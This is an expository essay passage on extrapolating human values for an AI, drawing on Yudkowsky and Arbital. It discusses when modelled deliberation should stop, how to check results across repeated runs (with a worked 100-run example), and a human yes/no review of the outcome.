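The simplest rule, stopping when the answer no longer changes, can stop at a wrong answer. Many participants in the experiments settled on wrong answers within seconds, and fanatics keep theirs for life. A rule based on distance would stop once the person as she is now could no longer follow the explanation, even with years of teaching. It would keep the extrapolation close to Norlin's limited adviser but lose any real progress beyond that point. Yudkowsky suggests a mixed rule. The AI would extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one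 another and don't conflict with warnings from more distant extrapolation. If that failed, it would try once more with a different order of evaluation, and give up if that failed too.

Designers should set the rule for when deliberation stops before they see any results. Someone who chooses the stopping point afterwards can choose one that gives the answer they want, just as a researcher who chooses an analysis after seeing the data can usually find a significant effect. Yudkowsky would allow programmers perhaps three attempts at defining what humanity wants, and says they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen.

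An AI could use questions with known answers to estimate when a person should stop deliberating. It could model her forecasting events whose outcomes it knows and she doesn't, then compare her accuracy after an hour, a week and a year of thought. If she became less accurate with longer thought, designers would have a strong reason to distrust her longer reflections on values too. Steady improvement would be only weak evidence that those reflections are reliable, because questions about values may lack whatever made longer thought improve her forecasts.

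The AI should also keep the person's early answers and compare them with her late ones. When they differ, it can give her early self the new fact or argument without the year of thought that led to it. If she changes her mind at once, the fact or argument itself is probably the cause. If she changes her mind only after a year of going over the question, the cause may be repetition. But some true conclusions take years to understand, as long proofs in mathematics do. A misleading argument can also persuade her at once, so the AI would need to present the best replies along with it.

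Arbital has a useful fallback for cases where a person's extrapolated preferences depend on how the AI explains things. Its example is a person with circular pizza preferences. If what she would want after learning about the inconsistency varied wildly with how the AI explained it, the AI should return to simpler help, such as letting her pick her own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

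The remaining precaution is to run the extrapolation many times, varying the order of the questions, the person's mood and the first argument she hears. Yudkowsky's proposal already calls for something similar, since it has the AI predict a range of possible results rather than a single answer. Averaging one person's repeated guesses removes passing errors, and repeated runs would do the same for errors that depend on where she started.

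### A hundred runs that split

Suppose an AI models one person's thinking about whether to ban some practice, in 100 runs with different starting points. After a week of subjective time, 70 runs favour the ban and 30 oppose it. After a year, the runs are evenly split. If the runs are independent, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point shift.

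Under the original inference, the year's answer should be the best guide, but it is a tie. Whether a designer should go back to the week's answer, which had a majority, depends on how the runs changed between the week and the year. The table shows two possibilities that both fit the totals exactly.

| What happened between the week and the year | Favour ban both times | Switch to opposing | Switch to favouring | Oppose both times |
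|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs change in one direction only | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| The year's answer is a coin toss | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

If 20 runs switched to opposing the ban and none switched the other way, they may have found a good argument that the others haven't reached. The AI can show it to the 50 runs that still favour the ban. If most of them also switch, opinion was still shifting at the time of the tie, and going back to the one-week answer would restore a mistaken one.

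If the answer after a year is a coin toss, half of the runs on each side have switched, and the extra thought has erased whatever the 70 to 30 majority rested on. That is good if the majority came from a first impression that most of the runs shared, but bad if the reasons for the ban were sound and were forgotten or obscured by weaker ones. The counts can't distinguish these cases, so the AI has to examine the reasons as well as the verdicts.

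The majority for the ban did not grow between the week and the year, which rules out the simple account in which people steadily accumulate evidence that, on balance, favors the ban as they think.

The AI would have no good basis for acting on either answer until it could explain the change. Two runs picked at random agree 58% of the time after the week and only 50% after the year, so spread has increased. Yudkowsky's preference for warnings doesn't help much, because half of the runs end in a warning against the practice and the other half in a warning against banning it. He would want the AI to leave the question for people to decide.

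Now suppose that all 100 runs had opposed the ban after a year. This would be much more reassuring than a tie, but it would not prove them right. The runs all start from the same person, so they share her upbringing, blind spots and any bias that doesn't depend on her mood or the order of the questions. They also share any error in the AI's model of her. More runs would make the count more precise without removing a shared bias, and adding other people would not remove the biases that most people have.

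Stopping deliberation early also makes agreement easy to get. If the AI ran 100 copies of a typical person on the bat-and-ball problem and stopped them after three seconds, most would say 10 pence. A rule that stopped wherever agreement was greatest would choose that moment over a later one when half had found the right answer. Yudkowsky therefore insists that the process must not create agreement where none exists, and he wants a person to check that the result makes sense.

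The check could lead people to wrongly reject the AI's plan. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks building such an AI and rejecting the future it planned because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But if they had refused to look, they might have missed a fault that destroyed the world. As a compromise, Arbital suggests that a single person see the result and answer only yes or no. That person would have to judge the outcome of centuries of modelled thought after an ordinary human amount of deliberation.
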